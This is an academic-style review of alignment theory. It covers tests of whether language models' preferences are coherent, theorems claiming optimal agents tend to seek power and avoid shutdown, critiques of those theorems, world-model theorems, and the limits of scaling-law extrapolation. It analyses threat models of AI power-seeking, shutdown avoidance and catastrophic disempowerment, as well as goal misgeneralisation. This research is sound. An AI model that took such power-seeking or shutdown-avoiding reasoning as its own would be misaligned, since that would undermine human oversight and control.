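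In most cases, a mixture of rankings predicted left-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking did. In the car dilemmas, the best fit for DeepSeek-R1 14B used the equivalent of nearly five rankings, while the best fit for Gemma 4 31B used only one. For jokes, the best fit for Gemma 4 used about three, so the number of rankings that best describes a model's choices can vary by subject. Chawla and colleagues offer the mixture only as an as-if model.

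Some of the inconsistency came from muddled factual knowledge rather than from values. Denver is the nineteenth-largest city in the United States by population, but it came third in two of the rankings fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B and forty-first in the main one.

### Errors that repeat and errors that scatter

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use "incoherence" for a property of mistakes. They wanted to know whether an AI system that fails will fail in the same way every time, as it might if it were pursuing the wrong goal, or in a different way each time. They split a model's error into two parts:

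error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how widely its individual answers scatter around that average. Incoherence is variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model makes exactly the same mistakes every time, and 1 if all of its error comes from variance.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and A is correct. Write an answer of A as (1, 0) and an answer of B as (0, 1). If a model answers A in six runs out of ten, its average answer is (0.6, 0.4). In the simplest version of the formula, which uses squared distances,

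bias² = (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.4)² = 0.32,

variance = 0.6 × (0.4² + 0.4²) + 0.4 × (0.6² + 0.6²) = 0.48.

The error is 0.80, so the incoherence is 0.48/0.80, or 0.6. Hägele's main results use a version with logarithms, but the squared version gives the same overall pattern.

A model's measured incoherence can rise as the model becomes more accurate, even if its variance stays the same. If the model is wrong in nine runs out of ten, bias² is 1.62, variance is 0.18 and incoherence is 0.1. If it improves until it is wrong in only one run out of ten, bias² falls to 0.02 and variance is still 0.18, but incoherence rises to 0.9 because variance now makes up most of the remaining error.

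Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all released in the first half of 2025. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, programming, and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 runs of each. In every setting, incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Even among runs on the same question, errors were more incoherent in those longer than the median than in the shorter ones, with about the same accuracy, so the pattern wasn't only because harder questions take longer.

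Size had mixed effects on coherence. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their errors were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as consistent or less so, although this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As these models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggests they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it consistently.

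Variance is easier to reduce than bias if a system can try again. Averaging four independent answers in the example above would cut the variance from 0.48 to 0.12 and leave bias² at 0.32, so incoherence would drop from 0.6 to 0.27. Averaging can't correct an irreversible action that an agent has already taken, such as deleting the wrong database.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. I think this is plausible for tasks like the ones they tested, but scattered errors don't show that a system lacks a stable goal. A chess player who always wants to win may blunder differently in every game. Consistent errors don't reveal a goal either, since someone who always says that Sydney is the capital of Australia is just misinformed. The tasks also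 had clear correct answers. The researchers worry that when training rewards the wrong thing, bias will come to dominate as models improve.

### What the coherence argument predicts

A program could store a ranked list of the 500 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and always pick the higher of any two. Its choices would never form a cycle, and a utility function would predict all of them. But it would have to guess where to rank an improved version of an outcome if that version wasn't on the list, so it would do badly on Ajayi's ladders. If it could also write essays, it would write no better for its top outcome than for its bottom one. Its answers to science questions could be consistently wrong or vary widely, since the list has nothing to do with them. All these studies could therefore be right, because one system can be perfectly coherent by one measure and very incoherent by another.

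The program also shows that a coherent fit isn't enough for goal-directedness. The fits in *Utility Engineering* do escape the objection that any behaviour maximizes some utility function, because they assign utilities to named outcomes and predict choices that the researchers held back, which wouldn't work for a random chooser. But the program never acts to bring about the outcomes it ranks highest, as a goal-directed system would. Zhou and Ackerman came closest to testing for such behaviour and found no sign of it.

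The coherence argument is about dominated strategies, so it predicts that capable systems will have few cycles among the choices they act on, whatever the order or wording of the options, since a dealer could choose both. Wang's measure comes closest to testing this prediction. Some of the failures on Ajayi's test are also cycles. For example, a model has a cycle if it chooses a generator over a holiday, a better generator over the first one, and the holiday over the better generator. But a drop from 95 per cent to 90 per cent along a ladder fails Ajayi's test without creating a cycle. The argument makes no prediction about Hägele's measure, because a maximizer with limited abilities could make either kind of error.

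All these tests also present each choice separately. A money pump needs a series of trades, and none of these teams offered a model such a series and counted the model's losses.

Even a clear fall in preference cycles would support the coherence argument only if rival explanations didn't predict it too. A model that learns more geography will contradict itself less about the sizes of cities, but that isn't evidence that it has preferences about them. Similarly, a model that learns more about human opinions may rank outcomes more consistently even without any pressure to avoid exploitation. *Utility Engineering* itself suggests that shared training text explains why larger models' rankings resemble one another. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train some systems in markets where other traders exploit inconsistent choices, and compare them with equally capable systems that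 never faced such a market.

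## What theorems about power and world models show about trained systems

Even if an AI system pursues goals, the coherence theorems don't identify them. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, which Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made well known, people can still predict some of the system's behaviour because the same few means are useful for almost any goal. For example, a system that aims to make paperclips and one that aims to cure cancer could both use money and computers, and being switched off would keep either from making much progress.

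Researchers have since proved theorems that seem to support this thesis, and others have proved that capable agents must have a model of the world. Both groups go from a proof to a claim about capable agents in general, but they rely on very different premises to connect the two.

### Counting reward functions

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) study Markov decision processes (MDPs), which are like one-player board games. The player chooses an action in each state, and the state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. A reward function assigns a number to every state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions so that the player collects as much reward as possible over time.

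Suppose a robot can go left, where it is shut off for good, or right, where it can choose one of three workshops and stay there forever. The robot's only goal is to maximize its average reward in the long run, so its best move depends on which of these four end states has the highest reward. If the four rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each end state is equally likely to have the highest, so the best one is on the right three times in four. With 999 workshops, it would be there 999 times in 1,000.

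Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as how well it can do from there, averaged over many reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of n options is worth n/(n + 1) on average. The robot's power is therefore 1/2 if it goes left and 3/4 if it goes right.

The theorem doesn't need independent rewards. Take any reward function, such as one that gives 10 for being off and 1, 2 and 3 for the workshops. With these rewards the robot should go left. But there are 24 ways to shuffle the four numbers among the end states, and 18 of them give the 10 to a workshop. Turner and colleagues prove that if one side of a fork contains a copy of everything on the other side, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour that side as favour the other, whatever reward function one starts with. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli strengthened this in *Parametrically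 Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) by proving that in one toy environment at least three quarters of the shuffled versions favour avoiding shutdown.

In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to one "game over" state and staying alive leads to thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them don't resemble the game's real score. But *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner's informal account of the theorems, describes a small environment in which the path with fewer options has about a 91 per cent chance of being optimal. This happens when the rewards come from a lopsided distribution and the agent discounts the future at a certain rate.

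### From the fork to a trained system

To conclude that real AI systems will seek power over people, someone needs at least three bridging premises:

1. Training produces systems that behave almost optimally.
2. Training produces goals in roughly the proportions in which the theorem counts them.
3. Having more options, in the theorem's sense, means having power over people.

Turner and colleagues acknowledged these gaps. They wrote that trained systems are rarely optimal in complex environments, though they expected their main conclusions to carry over. They also noted that designers try to choose good reward functions, so some of the shuffled versions are more likely than others. They did not yet know when agents that seek power, as they define it, would take power from others.

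The premise about how training produces goals is the hardest to defend. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives the example of someone who could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and who values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. If we shuffle the four values, as the theorems shuffle rewards, a crime gets the highest value in 18 of the 24 orderings. But nobody thinks that a decent person was lucky not to become a criminal, or that inventing further crimes would make that person more dangerous, because upbringing and moral learning don't pick values by shuffling them. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad made a similar complaint about ignoring designers. People want to know what will happen given the choices designers will make, not what would happen if designers used no judgement.

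Training doesn't always give a system the goals its designers intended, however. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It learned to value the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. If training leaves a system's goals partly open, counting the possible goals may help us predict which ones it will acquire. But we would have to count the goals that training could plausibly produce and weight each by its probability, and nobody knows how to do that yet.

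The count also depends on how we divide the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a network of states that the robot can never leave, in which it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has nine end states, there are now twelve in all, and the best one lies in Dreamland three times in four. By the same reasoning that implied the robot would tend to avoid shutting down, it would now tend to enter Dreamland.

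A defender can reply that a sensible agent would see nine ways of counting sheep as much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply but points out that it abandons the counting argument. If what matters is how the agent groups the states, we can't infer much from having drawn shutdown as one state and the alternatives as many. Goodman's grue example raised a similar difficulty, since what counted as simple depended on the language people started with.

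### Useful, pursued, and pursued to catastrophe

Thorstad also distinguishes three claims that people often conflate. The first is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of intelligent agents will actually pursue power. The third and strongest is that they will pursue it far enough to destroy or permanently disempower humanity. The argument that AI will cause such a catastrophe depends on the third claim.

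Something can be useful for most goals without people pursuing it by every available means. Money would help most people achieve their goals, and most pursue it to some extent, for instance by working for a salary. But few would rob a bank even if they were sure to get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Turner's theorem concerns what would be optimal for a given reward function. We can use it to predict what an agent will pursue only if that reward function captures everything the agent cares about. Even then, the theorem doesn't establish that the agent's success would harm anyone, since an agent could use power in Turner's sense to save whales.

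Thorstad is less convincing when he argues that advanced systems are unlikely to have catastrophic goals. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. The refusal shows that the model can state the objection, but it is weak evidence about what a more capable system would do, since Zhou and Ackerman found that models' stated preferences had little effect on their work.

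*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) defends a limited version of the thesis. Tarsney considers an expected utility maximizer whose goals are completely unknown, so that every outcome is equally likely to be the one it most prefers. He measures the agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give the possible outcomes. If one option lets the agent do everything the other does and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the option widens the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get it. Survival usually gives the agent more power than destruction, because an agent that survives can still do nothing.

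Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all of them and still predict what such an agent will probably do. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes and can press one of two buttons. The red button lets it rule out one outcome and makes the other three equally likely. The blue button lets it raise one outcome's chance to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that likes every outcome but one will press red, because red guarantees it an outcome it likes and blue gives it only a 5/6 chance of one. An agent that likes just one outcome will press blue, which gives it a 1/2 chance of that outcome instead of 1/3. We can't predict which button most agents would press without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

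Tarsney therefore thinks the thesis may predict little about AI systems in a world like today's, where even the most powerful agents can't control everything and seeking power has significant drawbacks. It would predict more if an AI system had a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because being able to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal. He doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and he doubts the coherence arguments for treating them as maximizers.

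One person's power, in Tarsney's sense, need not reduce anyone else's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each will accept whatever the others suggest, each has absolute power over the toppings. When people want different things and won't give way, one person's power does limit another's. Tarsney adds that precise probabilities may not matter much to someone worried about catastrophe, since even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent system seeks power would be alarming. That is a good reason to investigate the risk, but his theorems don't show that the chance is 50 per cent, because they start by assuming ignorance of the system's goals.

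### Turner's second thoughts

In May 2023 Turner added a note to his informal account of the theorems, calling it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". His main reason was that it gives an unrealistic picture of reward. In a similar note on *Seeking Power is Convergently Instrumental in a Broad Class of Environments*, he wrote that reward functions are not goals and that real policies are not optimal. During training, reward is usually a signal for adjusting a network's internal numbers, and as Levine warned, the resulting system may not adopt reward as a goal. For example, the agent that collected keys was rewarded for opening chests.

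Turner had earlier defended the work against Ngo by comparing it to a physicist's model of a spherical cow. A physicist can work out how such a cow would roll downhill and then ask which features of real cows change the answer. Similarly, researchers can find out why optimal agents avoid shutdown and then ask whether the same reasons apply to less capable ones. Ngo replied that some idealizations describe a different thing. He argued that an optimal policy that lists the best action for every state is more like a cheat sheet than a skill, so studying it may reveal little about skilled agents. Turner later wrote that Ngo had been right about optimal policies, though he still thought the theorems had interesting implications for systems that plan with an internal utility function.

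The defence has some merit, because the simple case led to Turner and Tadepalli's later theorems, which don't require optimal behaviour. They apply to many retargetable decision procedures, in which changing a setting, such as the utility function, changes the outcomes the procedure steers towards. If one choice leads to many more possible outcomes than another, most settings will steer the procedure towards that choice. This removes much of the need to assume that trained systems are nearly optimal. But the result is still about what happens under most settings, and engineers don't choose settings at random.

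### What competence requires

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, start from an agent's abilities rather than its possible goals. They ask whether an agent could become good at a wide range of tasks without learning how its environment works. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had suggested something like this when he argued that the world is its own best model. Richens and colleagues define a world model as a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

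They assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that the agent can see the current state, and that the rules never change. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other. Its goals are sequences of steps, such as reaching a door and then opening it, or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances, and for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If all this holds, then for every true probability P, someone can calculate an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

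|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof gives the agent a series of bets. Suppose that pushing a certain door opens it 80 per cent of the time. The agent can press a green button to bet that the door will open at most seven times in the next ten pushes, or a yellow button to bet that it will open more than seven times. Green has a 0.32 chance of winning and yellow 0.68, so a competent agent presses yellow. If we change seven to eight, the chances become 0.62 and 0.38, and the agent presses green. An observer who knows nothing about the door can see the agent switch at eight and estimate that the door opens about eight times in ten. If δ is 0.1, the agent may press the worse button only when its chance of winning is at least nine tenths of the better one's, so it can make mistakes only when the bets are nearly even.

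For this door, with δ at 0.1 and goals of depth 101, the formula guarantees an error of no more than 0.06. With goals of depth 10,001, the limit falls to 0.006. But if pushing the door breaks it once in 1,000 pushes, the limit at depth 101 is 0.0047, nearly five times the true probability, so an agent could be very competent by this standard and still be badly wrong about rare accidents.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results need not have such a model. To open the door with one action, the agent only needs to know that pushing works better than pulling. It will push whether the chances of success are 80 per cent for pushing and 20 per cent for pulling, or 8 and 2 per cent, so an observer can't recover the probabilities from its choices.

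A related 2024 theorem by Richens and Tom Everitt concerns agents that adapt to new environments rather than new goals. It shows that an agent that can adapt to a large enough range of changes must have learned what causes what. In a house where no one alters anything, a robot can rely on a red light and a warm radiator going together. If someone changes the bulb, the robot needs to know that the light doesn't heat the radiator.

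### Why the inference about world models travels further

Researchers can test much of the bridging premise for the world-model theorem by giving a system many tasks and counting its successes. They have no comparable way to observe how likely training is to produce different goals, so they may have nothing to measure that would settle a disagreement about how to count reward functions.

The theorem also avoids a weakness of results such as Savage's, which can attribute beliefs and a utility function to an agent that acts at random. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent succeeds, not that it is rational, and success at the bets on the door depends on how often the door really opens. They contrast their theorem with the "good regulator" theorem of 1970, which they argue shows only that, under certain assumptions, a good controller always does the same thing in the same state. People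 often cite the 1970 theorem as proof that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it, but a controller that did the same thing in every state would meet the theorem's condition without containing a model.

Competence is still hard to measure, because calculating δ requires knowing the best possible chance of success, which people rarely know outside games and simulations. A tester can also try only some goals, while the theorem applies only if the agent does well at every goal used in the proof. Richens and colleagues tested agents that fell short of this. They trained the agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals of every depth they tested. A simplified version of their method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. The environment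 was tiny, but the result suggests that the conclusion can still hold approximately when the premise is slightly false.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see everything and agents that choose partly at random. The guarantee is weaker for random choices. In the door example, with goals of depth 101 and δ at 0.1, the limit on the error rises from 0.06 to about 0.10. The guarantee also requires δ to be below 1/2, because an agent that chose its button by tossing a coin would have at least half the best possible chance of winning each bet, and we could learn nothing about the door from its choices.

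The theorem's modest conclusion also makes it easier to apply to trained systems. An agent that knows which button to press in every version of the bet already has the information about how often the door opens. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that a model can be recovered from the agent's choices, not that the agent uses one to plan, so the recovered model could be an as-if model. They hope that people will eventually extract world models from advanced AI systems and use them to check whether the systems' plans are safe. That would require a method that works for far more than 20 states, and a description of the world's states that people can understand.

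The theorem can't fill the gap in the argument about power either, because the same world model can serve opposite goals. A model of how doors work is equally useful to a robot designed to let people out and one designed to lock them in. The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it doesn't apply to environments with a permanent off state, the kind of end state that Turner's argument about shutdown depends on.

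## How far can a scaling law be extrapolated?

The theorems about power and world models hold wherever their assumptions do. A scaling law has no proof behind it, only its fit to the losses of models that researchers have already trained. The most widely used formula is the one that Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, made popular:

L(N, D) = e + a/N^α + b/D^β.

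N is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. D is the number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, in the training text. Researchers fit the other five numbers to measured losses. The term a/N^α is the loss due to the model being too small, and b/D^β is the loss due to training on too little text. Each is a power law, meaning that it shrinks by the same percentage every time N or D doubles. The floor, e, doesn't shrink. It is the loss that remains because the earlier text doesn't fully determine the next token. For example, after "My sister's name is", even a perfect model can only spread its probabilities over the likely names.

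*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) fitted the formula to results for a large collection of web text and got e ≈ 1.87, a = 521, b = 1,488, and α = β = 0.353. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, a/N^α is 0.078 and b/D^β is 0.077, so the predicted loss is 2.02. The floor, e, makes up more than nine tenths of that. Doubling both the parameters and the tokens cuts the other two terms by 22 per cent, which lowers the loss by only 0.03.

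The floor also depends on the training text and the test text, and *LLMs on the Line* (2025) defines a separate floor for each pair. For example, a model trained only on news will never learn everything that is predictable about computer code.

### Opposite advice from similar curves

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations. An engineer with a fixed amount of compute therefore has to choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters to work out the best choice. They concluded that with ten times the compute, engineers should make the model about five times larger and use only about twice as much text.

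Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded instead that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Hoffmann's team based this on training more than 400 models with between 70 million and over 16 billion parameters. Under their rule, ten times the compute should go into a model about 3.2 times as large, trained on about 3.2 times as much text. The two rules differ more as compute increases. For a thousandfold increase, Kaplan's rule gives a model 155 times as large and 6.5 times as much text, while Hoffmann's gives about 32 times as much of each.

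Hoffmann's rule follows from the formula if α and β are about equal. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives it by fixing the compute C, replacing D with C/(6N), and finding the N that gives the lowest loss. The best N is proportional to C^(β/(α + β)), so when α equals β, N and D both grow as the square root of C. With Muennighoff's constants, the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann's team trained the model Chinchilla at that ratio, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes most large models of the time as severely undertrained by comparison.

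*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) recounts how later researchers traced the disagreement to details of method. These included how long engineers warmed up the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training), whether they tuned such settings separately for each model size, and whether they counted the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers.

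Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding table out of the parameter count N because this gave cleaner fits. By their formulas, a model with 6 layers and lists of 512 numbers has 19 million parameters outside the table and 26 million in it. A model with 48 layers and lists of 1,600 numbers has 1.47 billion outside and 82 million in it. Leaving out the table therefore cuts the small model's count by 58 per cent and the large one's by 5 per cent, which changes the slope of any line through the two.

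Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their laws couldn't all hold indefinitely. According to their law for compute, loss would fall as C^(−0.05). But their rule for allocating compute made the training text grow so slowly that, by their law for limited data, loss could fall only as C^(−0.03). The two curves crossed at around a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7, though each figure could be off by a factor of ten. At least one law had to fail by that point, but as with Mercury's orbit, the conflict didn't show what was wrong. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the crossing might mark the lowest loss any model could reach on language. Hoffmann's result suggests a more mundane explanation. If the text grows as the square root of compute, the law for limited data gives C^(−0.0475), and the conflict almost disappears.

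### Forecasts made before the result

Extrapolation can still work very well. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of GPT-4's final loss on computer code outside its training data. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after the training run began, without using partial results, and the final loss matched the forecast closely.

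Outsiders can't repeat this calculation because OpenAI didn't publish GPT-4's size or compute. Marin, an open project that trains language models, registers its forecasts publicly. Marin's *About Delphi* reports that the project predicted the loss of a model with 25 billion parameters to within 0.2 per cent, using 300 times less compute than the model needed. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, describes a later forecast that a model with 129 billion parameters would reach a loss of 2.252. The finished model's loss was lower, which is a better result for the model but still an error in the forecast.

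These are advance predictions of the kind Ngo asked Yudkowsky for, and they justify a good deal of trust in similar forecasts. But the bridging premise was true largely because OpenAI made it true. It trained the small models with the same methods as GPT-4, and put much of the project into finding methods that behave predictably at every size. The forecast's success is much weaker evidence about a model trained differently.

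### Two curves that fit equally well

Suppose researchers train models whose compute varies by a factor of 100. Let x be a model's compute relative to the smallest of them, and compare two invented laws:

L = 1.5 + 1.5x^(−0.10) and L = 1.9 + 1.1x^(−0.152).

| x | Loss with floor 1.5 | Loss with floor 1.9 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 3.000 | 0.000 |
| 10 | 2.691 | 2.675 | 0.016 |
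| 100 | 2.446 | 2.446 | 0.000 |
| 10,000 | 2.097 | 2.171 | 0.074 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.877 | 2.035 | 0.158 |

Within the range of the experiments, the losses predicted by the two curves never differ by much more than 0.016. If repeated training runs vary by about that much, the researchers can't tell which curve is right, however good the fit. At a million times the smallest model's compute, the curves are 0.16 apart. Reaching a loss of 2.035 would take about 30,000 times the smallest model's compute under the law with the lower floor and a million times under the other, which is a large difference in cost. Beyond about 550,000 times, the lower curve drops below 1.9, a loss that no amount of compute could reach if the other law were true.

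A forecast as long as OpenAI's, a factor of 10,000, would extend from 100 to 1,000,000, and a measurement there would easily distinguish the curves. But other pairs of curves agree all the way to 1,000,000 and diverge afterwards, so a successful forecast would leave the same problem beyond that point.

### Why the floor is hard to measure

Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, checked their methods on models with 67 to 134 million, and tested the results at 268 million. They found that scaling laws do exist for models this small, but only if engineers search very thoroughly for good settings, such as the learning rate. Many researchers had concluded that the laws are unreliable at this scale. When Lourie and colleagues tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, no law was visible. With 16 they still couldn't estimate one reliably, with 64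 a law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it extrapolated accurately.

Small models are harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. Someone who tries four combinations therefore has a 28 per cent chance of finding a good one for the small model and a 73 per cent chance for the larger one. Small models will often look worse than they are, so the fitted curve will be wrong.

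The extrapolated floor was unreliable even with thorough tuning. Lourie and colleagues fitted curves to several separate samples, each with 128 runs at every size from 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data but diverged farther away, because small sampling errors had produced very different estimates of the floor.

This matters when engineers use scaling laws to choose between designs. Designers can have a language model rescale the numbers passing through it before each block of the network ("pre-norm") or after it ("post-norm"). Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to both designs at 4 and 34 million parameters and checked them at 134 million. Laws that gave each design its own floor did about as well as laws that gave both the same floor. But the laws with separate floors predicted that post-norm would overtake pre-norm at some larger, untested size, while the laws with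 a shared floor predicted that pre-norm would stay ahead. Lourie and colleagues preferred pre-norm because it did better close to the data, where the laws are most reliable, and was easier to tune.

A fitted floor may not be a real limit. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) concerns networks that compress and then reconstruct the internal activity of a language model. A large enough network can reconstruct everything perfectly, so the researchers expected no floor, yet the formula fitted much worse without one. They suspect that some of the activity has little structure and that its reconstruction improves very slowly as the network grows. When they trained on pure noise, the exponent was 0.04, so a network ten times larger removed only 9 per cent of the error. Over a limited range of sizes, an error that falls this slowly is easy to mistake for a floor.

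Conversely, a fit can underestimate the loss floor. *Predict before you train* (2026) applies Hoffmann's formula to models that classify particle jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. Some jets of different kinds look alike, so the floor must be above zero, but the fitted value was close to zero because the models were too small to reveal the floor.

The floor can't be higher than the lowest loss that any model has already reached. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses an extrapolated floor of 0.593 bits per byte of text. The best model it measured, Kimi-K2, reached 0.638. If the true floor is between those two figures, the best possible model's loss might be anywhere from barely lower than Kimi-K2's to 7 per cent lower.

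### More flexible curves

Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, tested Hoffmann's formula on Hoffmann's own data. When they fitted it to all the runs, it described them well, including the largest. When they fitted it only to runs that used less compute, its predictions were noticeably worse once the largest held-back run used fifty times as much compute as the largest run in the fit, and they got worse still as that ratio grew. Li and Maddison's own formula models the training process, including the random noise from adjusting a model on a small batch of text at a time. In their experiments, it extrapolated better than Hoffmann's, up to a thousand times the compute in the fit.

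A pure power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a formula that can join several straight segments with smooth bends. The formula can also describe models that get worse when some setting is too high. On held-out losses from Hoffmann's experiments, its typical error was 0.4 per cent, compared with 1.7 per cent for the standard formula. It extrapolated best in eight of nine comparisons on language, some of which involved downstream tasks.

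A formula this flexible could easily overfit, like the cubic curve through the measurements of a spring. Caballero and colleagues compared theirs with three simpler versions, all of which can approximate any smooth curve just as closely if they have enough terms. The full version still extrapolated better on most tests, and they credit the assumptions built into it, such as how a curve levels off when one resource runs short. They also found that, even in a simulation without noise, the formula could predict what happened after a bend only if some of the fitted points were close enough to the bend, a limit that more points farther away can't remove.

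A neural network can also learn the pattern. In *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz*, Zhang, Wen and Ma (2026) trained a language model on the records of more than 3,000 training runs to predict final loss from the full list of settings. Its error was 20 to 40 per cent lower than that of Hoffmann's formula on runs with up to ten times more compute than any in its training data. Part of this advantage comes from having the settings as input, since Hoffmann's formula predicts the same loss whether a run is tuned well or badly.

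The network still uses the formula, since it predicts only how far each run will depart from Hoffmann's curve. Zhang and colleagues found that it extrapolated better this way than when it predicted the loss directly. They don't expect it to work on a completely new type of network or a new body of text without further training. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) built a similar predictor for accuracy on downstream tasks.

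### Why loss might follow a power law

None of these methods can reveal a distant bend that left no trace in the data. Extrapolating far beyond the fitted range requires a reason to expect the power law to continue, such as the kind of local fact that Norton thinks every good induction depends on. Kaplan and colleagues compared their laws to the ideal gas law and hoped that someone would find a theory that explains them, as the motion of molecules explains the gas law. Such a theory would be valuable partly because it would show where the scaling laws fail, just as molecular theory shows that the gas law fails when molecules are crowded together.

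One family of explanations assumes a long list of things to learn, each of which reduces the loss by less than the one before. Suppose learning the nth item reduces the loss by 1/n^1.35, and a model with N parameters can learn the first N items. The items it doesn't learn then add roughly 1/(0.35 × N^0.35) to the loss, which is a power law with an exponent of 0.35. Li and Maddison use sums like this one and also assume that later items take longer to learn, which produces a similar law for the amount of training. On this account, the power law holds as long as the items keep following this pattern. If the remaining items suddenly reduced the loss by much less, the loss would flatten towards its floor sooner than the fit implies.

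Language contains patterns of this sort. According to Zipf's law, the nth most common word in a text appears about 1/n times as often as the most common one. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Debowski, 2025) derives neural scaling laws from Zipf's law in several steps and states the assumptions each step needs. These assumptions are idealizations, but readers can check each one separately.

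Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, went further and predicted the exponent for training data from two measurable facts about text. The first is that words further back help less and less in predicting the next word. If an ideal predictor sees the last n tokens, the gap between its loss and the lowest loss it can reach with more context shrinks as n^(−γ). The second is that the statistical connection between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, as n^(−β).

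A model can learn to use a connection only if it stands out from chance variation in the training text. In a text of D tokens, chance variation is about 1/√D, so the model can use connections up to the distance at which n^(−β) equals 1/√D. That distance is D^(1/(2β)). Putting it into the formula for the ideal predictor gives

L − e ∝ D^(−γ/(2β)).

For simple children's stories, Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ as 0.325 and β as 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. For Wikipedia articles the exponent was 0.141. Over most of the range they tested, both exponents matched the learning curves of models they trained, within the margin of error. They had to use trained models to estimate γ, so the prediction isn't completely independent of them, but quite different types of model gave about the same value of γ.

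This theory also predicts where the curve will bend. It should flatten when the distance a model could use approaches the longest passage it can read at once. Its slope should also change wherever the connections between tokens start weakening at a different rate. In the Wikipedia articles, that happens at a distance of about 32 tokens, near the edge of what the experiments could test. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens and can read passages of more than 100,000. Cagnetta and colleagues call it a pressing question whether their account still holds at that scale, so for now anyone who uses it to justify a long extrapolation has to assume that it does.

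Patterns in text may not fully explain why loss follows a power law. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained models on random walks through simple networks of points. Cagnetta and colleagues report that loss still followed a power law even when the data contained no obvious one. If several mechanisms can produce the same curve, a good fit doesn't identify which one produced it, and the mechanisms may fail at different points.

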